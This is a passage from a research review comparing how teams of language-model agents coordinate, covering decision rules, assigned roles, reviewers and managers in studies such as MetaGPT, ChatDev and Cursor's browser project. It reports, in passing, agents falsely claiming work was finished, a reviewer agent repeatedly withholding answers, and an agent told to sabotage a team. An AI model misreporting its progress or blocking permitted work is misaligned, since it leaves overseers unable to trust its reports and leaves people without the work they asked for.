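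Larger groups gained less from talking. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven, though the larger groups worked on different tasks.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repeated HiddenBench with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. Groups whose agents only forwarded their private facts were right about 96% of the time. When the same number of tokens was spent on agents working separately, at least one agent was right only 65% of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among their answers would have done worse than the group.

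### How compromise loses the best answer

A group can also lose a good answer that one of its members already has. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three agents on versions of the Wason puzzle. When exactly one agent started with the right answer, the group's average final score fell below that agent's starting score in about half of the runs. Human groups did the same in 53–79% of cases, depending on how varied their first answers were.

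Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied how teams lose such answers. In one task, four agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent had NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. A team's error was the sum of how many places each item was from its correct position.

When the team didn't know which member was the expert, its error was 79% higher than the expert's alone. When the researchers named the expert and urged the others to defer to it, the error was still 82% higher, so finding the expert was not the main difficulty. Earlier research found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

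In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heating unit would be of little use because the crew would land on the light side of the moon in heated suits. Another agent said the expert had raised valid points but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise.

Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item 13th and the others rank it 7th. If they meet in the middle at 10th, the others' error falls from six places to three, but the expert's rises from zero to three. Compromise can therefore make the group more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one.

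On the moon task, teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further short of their expert (a correlation of 0.55), and teams that deferred more to the expert did better. A correlation can't prove that compromise caused the losses. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because developers train them to be agreeable, but didn't test models without that training. Larger teams also fell further short, presumably because each additional member dilutes the expert's view.

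The ranking tasks used two old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also tested teams that mixed models of different strengths, some as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Team | Team told who was strongest on each question | Best single member | At least one member correct |
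|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

The paper reports that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their experts on these tests. Those figures compare the first column with the last, which shows what a team would score if it picked a correct answer whenever any member had one. No single member scored that high. Teams scored at most two points below their best single member on four of the tests, and 10.5 points below on MATH-500. When teams knew which member was strongest on each question, they beat the best single member on four of the five tests.

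The loss of expertise is therefore clearest in the ranking tasks. One likely reason is that agents can compromise between two rankings, but usually not between two answers to a factual question.

Compromise also protects a team from a bad member. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the others, the team's results hardly changed.

### Rules for ending a discussion

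A group can adopt a decision rule without appointing a manager for the whole job. The main options have different weaknesses:

| Rule | Stalling | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss until everyone agrees | Ends quickly if the agents lean the same way, but may otherwise never end | Offers little protection against an error that all the agents share |
| Majority vote | Ends unless there is a tie | Can outvote a lone agent that is right |
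| Deadline with a default decision | Always ends | Depends on the default and on which facts came up in time |
| Named decider | Ends if the decider is willing to decide | Depends on the decider's judgment and bias |

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven versions of voting and consensus in groups of three agents running on Llama 3. Voting did much better on two of three reasoning tests and about as well as consensus on the third. Consensus did slightly better on all three knowledge tests. The agents had to talk for three rounds before they could vote, so the average of 3.38 rounds for voting, compared with 1.42 for consensus, doesn't show that voting is slower.

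Agreeable agents can even stall a vote. Under approval voting, where each agent may vote for as many answers as it likes, the groups failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases, often because agents voted for every answer.

The best rule may also depend on the model. In a test of legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally worked better for models with at least 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Voting worked better for models with about 8 billion parameters, which tended to adopt the first or dominant view.

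Agents may not need to discuss a question before voting on it. In the question-answering tests described earlier, from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), a majority vote on five separate answers beat debate. Having a central agent merge the answers after each round worked even less well than debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, groups with a central agent were right at most 66.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a single agent.

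Choi and colleagues explain mathematically why debate adds so little. They treat an agent's belief as a tally of support for each answer. Suppose 6 out of 10 points support the right answer, and the agent then reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs. On average, three of those answers will be right, which makes the tally 9 out of 15, still 60%. Some groups will drift toward the right answer and others away from it, but debate won't raise the average support for it. The model leaves out new facts and the quality of arguments, so it doesn't apply to hidden profiles.

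Extra time doesn't reliably help either. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiment, more rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy. When Shao made groups continue to a fixed limit instead of stopping once they agreed, the share of them that ended in agreement hardly changed.

A deadline can at least prevent stalls if it comes with a default outcome. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes that agents editing a shared knowledge base reject any proposal still open at its deadline, and that they limit how often anyone can dispute or resubmit it. Every proposal then ends within a known maximum time, though a good one may be rejected because nobody reviewed it. The number game had a deadline but no default, so a group that ran out of rounds ended with no decision.

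An agent appointed to decide can choose a correct answer that a vote would miss. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model ranked eight finished answers to each question. The model's first choice beat the majority vote by 4.3 to 10.6 percentage points on five tests. When correct answers were present but outnumbered, the model did better than the vote on 54.5% of questions and worse on 24.5%. The merging agent in Choi and colleagues' study did badly, perhaps because it ran on a small model and wrote a new answer each round instead of choosing a finished one.

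The decision then depends heavily on the decider's own tendencies. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department that discussed 20 patients with a compressed spinal cord in the neck. They kept the medical reports the same and changed only the prompts for the deputy chair and the chair, who made the decision. The chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs when it had no persona, 93% when autocratic and 2% when avoidant. The avoidant chair usually ordered more tests first, so naming a decider doesn't guarantee a quick decision.

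The prompts told the autocratic chair to decide quickly and the avoidant one to seek more evidence, so these chairs were partly following instructions. But more than half of each effect remained when the prompts described only the chair's character.

With either persona, the chair also became more consistent, making the same decision in all three runs for 85–90% of patients, compared with 50% without a persona. This doesn't make its decisions more reliable, because a chair that decides to operate in 93% of runs regardless of the patient would make the same decision in all three runs about 80% of the time.

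A leader that steers the discussion without making the decision seems to add little. In *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Kwak (2026) tested programs that imitate three leadership styles, for example by telling agents to revise an answer or explore an alternative. The programs did better than a simple vote on the agents' first answers in only 2 of 36 comparisons, both on questions where the majority's first answer was often wrong.

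Pitre and colleagues likewise found that a hierarchy made groups switch between answers less often but didn't reduce their overall failure rate. Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures either. Letting agents look up evidence helped far more. On questions that require several linked facts, it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

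## What do assigned roles and written procedures add?

Appointing a decider settles only how a group ends its discussions. A developer can go further and write down, before any work starts, what each agent does, in what order, and what it hands to the next agent. In 2023, two research groups built such teams by copying the organization of a software company.

### MetaGPT and ChatDev

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) gave five agents the roles of product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. Each agent writes a document in a fixed format and posts it to a shared pool instead of chatting with the others. An agent starts work only when the documents it depends on are in the pool.

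Their worked example opens with a request for a drawing program, but the documents they print belong to a color meter, which shows the color values of the spot under the mouse pointer. The color meter goes through five steps:

1. The product manager writes a requirements document with goals, descriptions of what users want and a comparison with existing color pickers.
2. The architect chooses the software libraries and lists the files the program needs, including one called color_picker.py.
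3. The project manager turns each file into a task.
4. The engineer writes the files one after another.
5. The tester writes tests and looks for bugs. In the original code, it could go through up to five rounds of testing and fixing, according to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), which reran that code as a baseline.

The example contains a mistake that such documents should prevent. The tester left a comment suggesting that someone might move the color picker to a file named color_picker.py, but the engineer had already put it there, as the architect specified. The tester also commented out the line that loads the file, so the printed test can't run by itself. Even a working version would check only that the program remembers a color, not that it reads one from the screen.

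*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relies on conversation instead. It splits design, coding and testing into five subtasks and gives each one to a pair of agents, one that instructs and one that responds. If someone asks for a game of Gomoku (five in a row), agents first agree on the design and then write the code. A reviewer then discusses the code with the programmer, and a tester reports the errors that appear when the game runs. The responding agent can ask for missing details, such as the exact name of a library, before it answers. A pair stops after ten rounds, or sooner if two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged. Only the pair's result goes to the next pair.

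### What the first comparisons showed

Each group of researchers found its own system to be the better one:

| | MetaGPT's researchers | ChatDev's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Score | How well the program runs, from 1 to 4 | Completeness × ability to run × match with the request, from 0 to 1 |
| MetaGPT | 3.9 | 0.15 |
| ChatDev | 2.1 | 0.40 |
| A single agent | 1.0 (AutoGPT) | 0.14 (GPT-Engineer) |

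The two tests used different models, tasks and scores, so they don't settle whether agents should exchange documents or talk. The test that favored MetaGPT also covered only seven programs. In the ChatDev test, MetaGPT barely beat a single agent that wrote its program in one step, although MetaGPT used four times as many tokens.

Hong and colleagues also tested MetaGPT on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. It solved 85.9%, compared with a published 67% for GPT-4 alone. But when they reran GPT-4, it averaged between 72% and 81%, depending on how they worded the prompt and extracted the code from the answer. In their tests, letting the engineer run its code and fix errors added 4.2 percentage points to MetaGPT's score. Without that step, the five-role team would have solved about 81.7%, almost the same as GPT-4's highest average, so the roles may have added very little on these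 short tasks.

Both groups tried removing roles. On two larger tasks, MetaGPT's engineer working alone got the lowest possible score for whether its code ran, while a team of four roles got the highest. But the engineer's instructions are written for an agent that will be given a design, so it is probably a weaker baseline than an agent told to do the whole job.

When Qian and colleagues deleted the roles from ChatDev's prompts, its score fell from 0.40 to 0.22, the largest drop from any change they tried. But the deleted text also included instructions about the product, such as telling the programmer to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote command-line programs. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing those instructions rather than from losing the division of labor.

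### How teams with roles fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Expert annotators read 150 traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did, without a list of problems to look for. They named the problems they found and revised the definitions until people labeling separately reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then applied the list of 14 problems to a larger set of traces.

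| Kind of failure | Share of all failures | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system and its instructions | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), violating the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

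The percentages in the table are shares of all failures, so they don't measure how often a team failed. Only 1.5% of failures came from an agent disobeying its role. The agents apparently kept to their roles most of the time and still failed, often because they had no good way to tell whether they had done the job they were assigned. For instance, one ChatDev agent responsible for checking a chess program confirmed that the code compiled but never checked whether the game followed the rules of chess.

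Cemri and colleagues then tried to fix ChatDev. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new workflow, which sent the code back for revision until a senior agent approved it, raised the rate to 40.6%. These rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the gains were a few programs, and most attempts still failed.

The study had no comparison group without roles, so it can't show which failures the roles prevented. The list has no entry for two agents independently choosing the same task, presumably because these systems assign the tasks. Some of its other entries may not apply to groups such as the AI Village. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations arise when agents share one running process, but not when each agent keeps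 its own context. These three make up about a fifth of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted.

A list based on 150 traces probably includes the main kinds of failure. When Pitre and colleagues drew random samples of 50 from their 3,211 failed discussions, the samples contained every broad category in their own list, but only about 81% of the 26 detailed labels. Poor information sharing was among the rarest labels, even though groups often fail on hidden profiles. The label is probably rare because someone reading a transcript can't easily notice a fact that an agent never mentioned.

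### Three things called a role

People use the word "role" for at least three different arrangements:

- **A job title.** The prompt says who the agent is supposed to be. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reprints the prompt for ChatDev's chief executive, which describes the agent as a "leader, manager, and executor". It lists broad responsibilities, but nothing in the printed description rules out doing another agent's job.
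- **A duty with limits.** The prompt says what the agent must do and what it must leave to others. One bakery agent might have to write the order form without touching the database. Such limits reduce overlap, but they can also leave the safety of the whole product to nobody, as they did in the sepsis teams.
- **Exclusive access.** Only one agent can use a certain tool or change a certain file. The software enforces this, so it holds even if an agent forgets or ignores its instructions. A lock gives an agent this kind of role for a short time.

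MetaGPT's roles differed in their tools as well as their titles and duties. For example, the product manager could search the web, and the engineer could run code. Comparing MetaGPT with a single agent therefore can't show which part of a role made a difference. Two studies from 2026 separate these parts more carefully.

### Titles, procedures and tools

In the February 2026 study *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini had to write programs that make predictions from data. The researchers kept the model and data the same and varied only whether the agent got a professional title, a written procedure based on how experts approach such problems, or a tool that described the data, for instance by listing which values were missing.

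The table gives F1 scores for the four datasets on which the agent had to sort items into categories. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases the program finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| Dataset | No role | Title "data scientist" | Procedure, no title | Data tool, no title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
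| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.3 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

Giving the agent a title or letting it write its own plan first made almost no difference. The expert procedure helped a lot on three datasets, with or without a title. On Yelp, adding a title to the procedure produced perfect scores. Such scores are unusual when predicting a review's star rating, so the program may have used a column that revealed the answer.

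One explanation in the study is that a tool helps an agent that lacks information, while a procedure helps one that lacks a method. This fits the results better than the study's conclusion that giving an agent a capability helps only when it constrains how the agent works. The data tool prescribed no way of working, yet it raised the WiFi score from 37.3 to 62.0. On EU-IT, though, the tool apparently misled the agent by drawing its attention to features of the data it couldn't use well.

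The researchers ran each configuration once, with an old and fairly weak model, and a stronger model may already know the expert procedure. They also tested one agent at a time, so no other agent lost access to the tool. The pairs of coding agents in ParallACT provide better evidence on exclusive access. They succeeded far more often when they named one agent as the owner of the disputed code, but they chose the owner themselves, and only their agreement enforced that choice.

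### Deleting the role instructions

The November 2026 study *Beyond Division of Labor* tested teams made up of three copies of one model, which worked on competition mathematics as a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The planner had to break the problem down without solving it, the executor solved it, and the reviewer criticized the answer and decided whether to submit it. The researchers then replaced the three prompts with a single one, telling each agent that it was one of three working on the problem and should continue the work.

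Without assigned roles, all three agents usually gave their own final answer in the first cycle, which they rarely did with roles. The role instructions therefore did divide the work, though largely through one rule that forbade the planner to answer.

This division of labor did not improve the first answer. Accuracy was the same with and without roles for gemma-4, about the same for Llama 3.3, and 5 percentage points higher without roles for gpt-oss. A planner that runs on the same model as the executor adds no knowledge of mathematics, so there is little reason to expect a gain. If a model's answers vary between attempts, three agents that each attempt the problem have more chances to get it right.

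### How a reviewer can block feedback

The roles made a large difference after a wrong first answer. Each team had six cycles. Whenever the third agent approved an answer, it went to an evaluator that knew the solution, and the evaluator either accepted it or sent back a hint. The researchers measured recovery, the share of teams with a wrong first answer that ended with a right one. These are the results for gemma-4:

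| Team | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Roles, with feedback | 22.2% |
| No roles, with feedback | 60.9% |
| No roles, without feedback | 5.1% |

Teams without roles recovered far more often than teams with roles, as long as they received the same kind of feedback. The same was true for the other two models, and for the two models the researchers also tested on college science problems. With gemma-4, teams without roles got 92.1% of all their mathematics answers right in the end, compared with 84.6% for teams with roles.

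The reviewer explains much of this gap. In runs where the first answer was wrong, teams with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers, including the first, while teams without roles submitted 3.20. In 84 of the 316 such runs by teams with roles, the team ran out of cycles without submitting anything, so it received no hints. The prompt forbade the reviewer to approve an answer right after a failure, but this rule applied to only 19% of its refusals, and it may have made the rest because it was told to find faults.

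To test this, the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whether or not the reviewer approved. On a sample of 400 problems, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. This was a single run with one model, but it suggests the roles did harm mainly by giving one agent the power to withhold answers.

Roles seem to help with recovery only if the team with roles is compared with the team that had no feedback (22.2% against 5.1%). An experimenter could easily make this misleading comparison by accident, because the evaluator's hints reached the agents through a slot in the role prompts, so deleting the prompts also deletes the hints. Without any sign that its answer was wrong, the team usually submitted the same answer again.

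A cautious reviewer could still be worthwhile when each check takes a lot of work, for example because a person has to do it. In this study checking took no effort, and the evaluator had the right answer, which is rare outside a test. But the reviewer's caution did not make the first submitted answer more accurate, which it would have to do to be useful when checking is harder.

The researchers also tried a version in which software enforced the roles. The planner had to fill in a form with no field for a final answer, only the executor could write one, and the reviewer could only accept or reject it with comments. This is close to exclusive access, and no planner gave a final answer in the first cycle. A model judging a sample of first cycles still found no real division of labor in 7–19% of them, because a planner can work through the whole problem without stating the result.

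With enforced roles, teams submitted answers more often, and Llama 3.3's recovery rose from 1.4% to 13.9%. But between 8% and 17% of runs never finished because an agent kept filling in its form incorrectly. If those runs count as wrong, enforcement lowered gemma-4's overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points and made no significant difference for the other two models.

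## When does a group without a manager do better than one with a manager?

A manager, an agent that gives tasks to other agents, could prevent several of the failures described so far by giving each agent a different task and keeping track of the whole job. But it can also divide the work badly, keep the others waiting, or hold back a good answer, as the reviewer in the mathematics teams did. The software company Cursor tried groups with and without managers on one large project. Several experiments have since compared the two directly, with results that at first seem to conflict.

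### Cursor's successive designs

Cursor wanted AI agents to write a web browser from scratch. A single agent lost track of the work and often reported that it had finished when it was far from done, according to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*. The company then tried a group without a manager, which Lin's January 2026 post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, also describes. The agents had equal status and shared a file that listed what each one was doing. An agent read the file, claimed a task and updated its status. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two could claim the same task.

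Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without holding it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got only as much done as one to three agents would, because they spent most of their time waiting.

The lock covered the whole list, so only one agent could hold it at a time. If an agent working alone holds the lock for a fraction h of its time, a group of any size can do at most 1/h times as much work as that agent. When h is one half, twenty agents can do no more than two agents' worth of work. In Carlini's compiler project, each task had its own lock, so 16 agents could hold 16 locks at once. Cursor's slowdown is therefore mainly evidence against its type of lock.

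Cursor next let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents made small, safe changes to avoid conflicts with one another, a problem that no lock could fix. None of them took on the hard problems or saw a feature through, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

Cursor then stopped giving its agents equal status. A planner wrote a plan, and an executor took responsibility for carrying it out and gave tasks to workers. After each round, a judge decided whether the group needed another one. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and the group couldn't easily change its plan partway through. Cursor therefore merged the planner and executor into a single agent that ran continuously. That agent paused at random, did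 the workers' jobs itself and declared the project complete too early. Lin thinks it had too many duties, since it had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when to stop.

The design that finally worked had many planners. One planner was responsible for the whole goal and wrote no code. It could pass part of the project to another planner, which could divide that part again. Each worker took one task, worked on its own copy of the code and reported to the planner that had requested the task. Workers didn't communicate with one another.

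Cursor also removed two safeguards. The first was an agent, called the integrator, that checked and merged all changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The second was a rule that the code had to be free of errors before every change. Under that rule, a single typo could stop everyone, and many agents would rush to fix it and overwrite each other's work. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady number of errors, which agents could clean up before a release. With this system, hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week.

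This is a company's account of its own research, without controls. Cursor changed its models and prompts along with its designs, and Lin writes that the prompts mattered more than the models or the harness. Better prompts or newer models might have made the equal agents bolder. Lin doesn't report how much of the browser worked under each design, or whether the equal agents would have failed again in a second run.

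### Managers who duplicate each other's work

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the design Cursor was using by July 2026. Some planners, the agents acting as managers, had been designing the same component twice because they were unaware of each other. Others knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes. Adding managers had moved the problem of dividing work from the workers to the planners, who now had to coordinate among themselves.

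In the newer design, planners must make the main design decisions themselves and make sure that no two parts of the project settle the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent reconciles any that contradict each other. When two changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them. Its role is similar to the old integrator's, but it handles only conflicts, so most changes don't wait for it. Agents can also flag a file that has grown too large, and the system blocks changes to it until another agent splits it.

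Cursor tested the old and new designs by having each rebuild the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. It scored the results on a set of database queries that the agents didn't know about. With four combinations of models, the new design passed 73–85% of the queries after four hours and the old one 11–77%. The difference in coordination was clearest when all the agents ran on Grok 4.5:

| Grok 4.5 agents | Old design | New design |
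|---|---|---|
| Running time | Under 2 hours, then paused | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

Both designs had planners, so the test can't show whether having a manager helps, but it does show that a group with managers can waste an enormous amount of work. Cursor also had two models each do the task alone but graded those runs only informally, so there is no usable single-agent baseline.

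Companies now sell both kinds of arrangement. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* describes a Cursor product in which one coordinator can direct thousands of agents. In the November 2026 version, several people can each direct a coordinator in a shared workspace, according to Khandelwal's *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a tool in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a message board, while a verifier checks their work.

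### Choosing roles in turn or all at once

In the March 2026 study *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Victoria Dochkina compared four ways of organizing a group, using the same model and tasks for each. The agents had to write answers to business problems, such as a plan for moving a company to a stricter security system. The four protocols worked as follows:

- In the Coordinator protocol, one agent reads the task and gives all the others a role and a phase of the work. They then work at the same time.
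- In the Sequential protocol, agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each reads what the earlier agents have finished, then picks a role for itself or decides not to take part.
- In the Broadcast protocol, all agents announce the role they intend to take. They read the announcements, make a final choice and work at the same time.
- In the Shared protocol, each agent reads a record of the roles that agents took in earlier tasks. They all then choose roles and work at the same time, without knowing what the others are choosing.

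A separate language model gave each answer 1 to 4 points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | Later test: 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | 0.503 | – |

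The later test left out the hardest tasks, so the two columns aren't comparable. In that test, Sequential groups averaged 14 of 16 points and Coordinator groups about 12.3. Groups running on DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 showed similar gaps.

In the pilot, groups with a manager did worse than agents that chose their roles in turn, but better than agents that chose at the same time. Dochkina attributes the poor results of the Shared protocol to agents taking the same roles. Announcing intentions first hardly helped. If two agents see that they announced the same role, both may switch to another.

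Agents in the Sequential protocol choose their own roles and see finished work, while agents in the Coordinator protocol do neither. Separating these effects would require a test in which a coordinator assigns roles and the agents then work in turn, and Dochkina reports no such test. Seeing finished work may explain most of Sequential's gain over Coordinator. Pairs of coding agents in ParallACT also did much better when they took turns, although each agent had a fixed requirement and no choice of role.

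The agents were free to choose their own roles, and they invented thousands of role names. Groups of 64 invented hardly more names than groups of eight, and in one set of ten tasks, 16 agents used 115 different names. They apparently chose a new role to suit each task instead of keeping the same one.

### The price of taking turns

Agents in the Sequential protocol work one at a time. If each needs one minute, 16 agents take 16 minutes. With a coordinator that takes a minute to assign roles, the other agents can work in parallel and finish a minute later. With 256 agents, the Sequential protocol would take more than four hours. Dochkina suggests running agents in batches, where each batch reads the finished work of the ones before it, but didn't test this.

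The scores also depend on a language model's judgment of written answers. Dochkina notes that such judges may prefer longer answers, which could favor the Sequential protocol if later agents keep adding to what earlier ones wrote. Nobody carried out the plans, so contradictions between parts of a plan lowered the score only if the judge detected them. In a shared codebase, a contradiction like that might break the program. The study also has no single-agent baseline, so one agent that kept revising its own answer might have done as well.

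Dochkina argues that only strong models benefit from organizing themselves. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when the agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5, the weaker model, scored higher with fixed roles (0.574) than with chosen ones (0.519).

This reversal may not apply when agents take turns. GLM-5 scored 0.800 under the Sequential protocol and 0.713 under the Coordinator, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, also did best with the Sequential protocol. A weaker model may struggle to guess a useful role in advance but manage to choose one once it can see what is missing from the finished work. Two models are too few to establish how capable a model must be.

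### The power to send work back

A manager may assign tasks, review the results or do both. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested only the power to reject work. The teams wrote reports on 43 laptops, using product data and customer reviews. Every team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, who always worked in the same order. In one version, the manager could send work back at most twice, and in the other, which the paper calls flat, it could only comment.

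Five language models rated the reports from 1 to 5. The flat teams' reports scored slightly higher on usefulness, averaging 4.72 compared with 4.62. The teams whose manager could reject work used 51.5% more tokens.

First drafts from the managed and flat teams did not differ significantly in length, vocabulary or hedging. When a manager asked for changes, the writer usually kept most of the text and added qualifications. The managed teams' final reports contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could" than the flat teams' reports. These revisions probably account for the managed teams' lower scores, although managers usually chose which drafts to send back, so weak drafts may have received more revisions.

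The difference in quality was small. Two human readers compared some of the reports and preferred the flat version in 21 of 39 choices, about what chance would produce. Nearly all the reports already had the laptops' specifications right, so the managers had few factual errors to catch. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should be able to demand changes when it can verify a fault, such as a missing section, but not when it only thinks the work could be better. They haven't yet tested that rule.

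The flat teams still had fixed roles and a fixed order, so they weren't left to divide the work themselves. The experiment suggests that a manager can help divide work without being a good judge of the result.

### Six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested groups on a wider range of work. In their centralized groups, a lead agent divided the task and combined the results. In decentralized groups, the agents discussed the task in rounds and settled on an answer. In a third kind of group, the agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. The table shows the approximate percentage of tasks that each arrangement completed, averaged over the models.

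| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Discussion, no manager | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Fixing software faults | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

On every task in the table, groups with a manager scored within about five points of groups that discussed the work. On financial analysis and planning, both kinds of group differed from a single agent by more than 20 points, so using a group mattered far more than whether it had a manager. On a sixth test, operating a computer by typing commands, groups with a manager completed 28% of the tasks and a single agent completed 34%.

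Managers didn't reduce communication either. An average run took about 7 turns for a single agent, 26 for a group without a manager and 28 for a group with one.

The study's best-known argument for managers is that they limit how much errors are amplified. Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, groups that discussed the work 7.8 times, and groups with a manager 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The amplification figures also didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other features of the groups.

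A more reliable finding is that groups usually stopped helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and test in software repair and command-line work. The office tasks are a partial exception, since groups that discussed the work slightly outperformed a single agent that completed 63%. As models improve, single agents will pass the 45% mark on more kinds of tasks, and groups will add less on those tasks, with or without a manager.

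The study is a limited guide to large projects. Most comparisons involved only a few agents and short tasks, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and arrangement, so individual scores on them are uncertain by around 20 points. Groups without a manager also mainly debated to reach a common answer, which is different from dividing up the parts of a browser.

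### Why the results differ

In the Minecraft tests, groups with a manager did slightly worse than groups that used discussion, even though the parts of the job depended on each other, because the manager split up a job that one agent could do in a few steps. A manager is more useful when a job is too large for one agent and has no obvious parts. Cursor's equal agents avoided the hard parts of the browser, while its planners turned them into tasks that a worker could finish.

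Agents can also get their tasks from something other than a manager, as Carlini's compiler agents did from failing tests. If the tasks are already known, a fixed list of assignments is enough. Such a list made Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams faster.

If the parts of a job depend on each other and there are only a few agents, letting them take turns may be better than appointing a manager, because each agent can see what the others have done. This works only if the job isn't urgent and the agents leave each other's work intact.

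Model ability also affects the choice, but differently for managers and workers. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in managed groups doing web research, groups with strong workers and a weak manager did better than groups with weak workers and a strong manager for all three model families. Cursor instead uses its strongest models as planners and cheaper ones as workers. In one comparison in the SQLite test, this cut the workers' bill from $9,373 to $411. All the newer groups in that test eventually passed every test query.

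The tasks may explain the difference. A web researcher has to judge which sources to follow, while Cursor's workers received detailed instructions from a planner that had a complete manual. Cursor didn't try strong workers with weak planners, so its results don't show which role needs the better model.

The case for some kind of management is strongest in large groups, because discussion grows quickly with the number of agents. If 100 workers each report to one planner, there are 100 links, compared with 4,950 if all the workers can talk to one another. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents and fitted a curve to the number of turns they needed. The curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7 that a single agent took. With a fixed budget, each agent would have little left for the work.

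Dochkina found no significant loss of quality when self-organizing groups grew from 64 to 256 agents. But she tested this on her easiest tasks, where groups of every size scored about 0.96, and around 45% of the agents in the largest groups did nothing. Extra agents do little harm if they stay idle, but they also add little.

Even in a large group, naming one agent as manager may not be enough. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, with up to 80 agents, telling the others to take assignments from a chief executive made little difference. One agent may be unable to direct 79 others well. Cursor's integrator, in a similar position, became a bottleneck, and Cursor's planners could handle hundreds of workers only by dividing the management too.

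## Can older task-allocation methods help language-model agents?

Decades before language models existed, computer scientists worked on ways to divide both tasks and their management among many programs. In some of their designs, agents bid for tasks that other agents announce. In other designs, agents respond to a shared record of the work instead of negotiating.

### The Contract Net

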